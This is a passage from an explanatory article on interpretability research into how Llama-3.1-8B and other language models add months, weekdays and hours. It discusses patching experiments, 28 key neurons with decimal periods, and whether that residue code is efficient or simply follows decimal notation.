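*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February.

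The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating a circle. If it did, crossing the end of the year would not affect its accuracy. With offsets of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was higher. Accuracy on hours fell similarly, from 100% to 61%.

The main evidence comes from patching, in which researchers copy part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into another and see how the answer changes. Feucht and colleagues first located the calculation in layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the prompt. They could swap the month or the number of months separately just before that layer's hidden neurons, but only the result just after them.

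They then patched between different tasks:

- Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". For sums of up to 24, such patches worked about as often as the model answers equivalent questions correctly by itself.
- Copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, more than 60% of such patches gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and the patch never made the model name a month.

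Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they gave different numbers after patching, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12 at layer 18. When the model answered a months question wrongly, patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, it computed 30 for "twenty months after October" but failed to convert it into June.

A circle appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The symmetry of the calendar therefore predicts how the model represents the months before and after the addition, but not how it adds them.

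For weekdays, patching gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues built this shift into their later tests but say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also haven't worked out how the model turns 14 into February, and they caution that other models may work differently. Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Twenty-eight neurons

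Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The researchers selected them by how strongly their outputs affect the part of the activity that holds the sum. They then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer, and measured the model's accuracy (for months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to one full cycle):

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
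|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| **Months** | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| **Weekdays** | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| **Hours** | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron multiplies two signals, unlike the ReLU neurons of the small networks. At least on the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one signal that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add (the offset). One neuron of period 5, for example, multiplies a signal for starting hours that are multiples of 5 by a signal for offsets that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. The product depends on both inputs jointly, as the angle-addition identities require.

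Each neuron in a group shifts the activity in its own direction on a plane. When the model computes the time four hours after 18:00, the shifts from the period-5 group add up to an arrow at the angle for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-10 group does the same for the last digit. The neurons are more organised than a set of unrelated rules, even though many of them would match a simple rule if examined one at a time.

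Goodfire, the company that took part in the research, writes in *A Geometric Calculator* that storing a number on many circles is a standard mathematical technique, though it probably looks "alien". It also explains why a model with a period of 100 would need shorter periods. On a circle of 100 steps, 17 is very close to 16 and 18, but parity separates it from both. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two parity neurons, the model's probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

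The waves in this layer only partly control the answer. Changing them moved the model's answer towards a chosen month on average, but the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, and the method failed on many individual questions. They also chose the cutoff for the 28 neurons by eye and probably missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the errors came from large numbers when only those 28 were active.

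If a model stores parity separately, it might get a digit wrong but its parity right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found this in multiplication by Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that reads numbers digit by digit. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Small Llama and Gemma models showed no such effect, so the pattern isn't universal, but they were also much less accurate, and their errors may have been closer to guesses.

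### An efficient code or decimal notation?

The periods 2, 5 and 10 make a wasteful residue code. A number's last digit determines its remainders modulo 2 and 5, so the code distinguishes only 10 numbers. With one cell per remainder, it takes 2 + 5 + 10 = 17 cells. The periods 2, 3, 5 and 7 also take 17 cells, but they distinguish 210 numbers.

Adding the periods 20, 50 and 100 extends the range only to 100. This may be why patching sometimes gave 114 instead of 14, since the two numbers look the same at all six periods. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months, because calculations with months never require them.

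The decimal periods look much better as a nested code. From 100 down to 2, the ratios between successive periods are 2, 2.5, 2, 2 and 2.5. In Wei and colleagues' theory of grid cells on a line, the number of cells is proportional to the sum of these ratios, which is 11. The theoretical minimum for the same overall refinement is 10.6, so the decimal periods are within 4% of optimal.

The six waves also separate the numbers well. If all six have equal weight on a 100-hour clock, the right answer scores 6 and the best wrong answer scores 3.5, a margin of 2.5. The wave of period 100 alone gives a margin of 0.002.

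Efficient coding might explain why a model uses several periods of different lengths, but it doesn't explain why so many models use these particular ones. Many other sets would do equally well. For example, multiplying every number on the clock by 3 turns the six periods into 2, 2.5, 3.3, 6.7, 16.7 and 33.3, and the margin stays exactly the same. In the nested theory, a constant ratio of 3 would be slightly better than the decimal ratios.

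Decimal notation explains the periods that stand out, which are divisors of 10 and 100 and already appear in the frequencies of numbers in text. The strongest evidence is the experiment with base 15, where changing the notation changed which remainders were readable. An efficient code for the size of a number shouldn't depend on how people write it. That experiment used small transformers trained only on addition, so it doesn't prove the same for models trained on text.

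Larger models can encode more than decimal remainders. In GPT-2, remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 could be read no better than chance. But in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues measured κ at 98.8% for 3, 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9. Since 7, 9 and 10 share no factors, their remainders together would distinguish 630 numbers. This looks more like an efficient residue code, but they only read the remainders from the embeddings and didn't test whether the model calculates with them.

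Training a language model on ordinary text with every number rewritten in base 15 would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. People would still have chosen round decimal numbers such as 50 and 100 when writing the text, so a spike at period 10 could remain. If the notation determines what the model can use in arithmetic, the readable remainders should shift to those modulo 3, 5 and 15.
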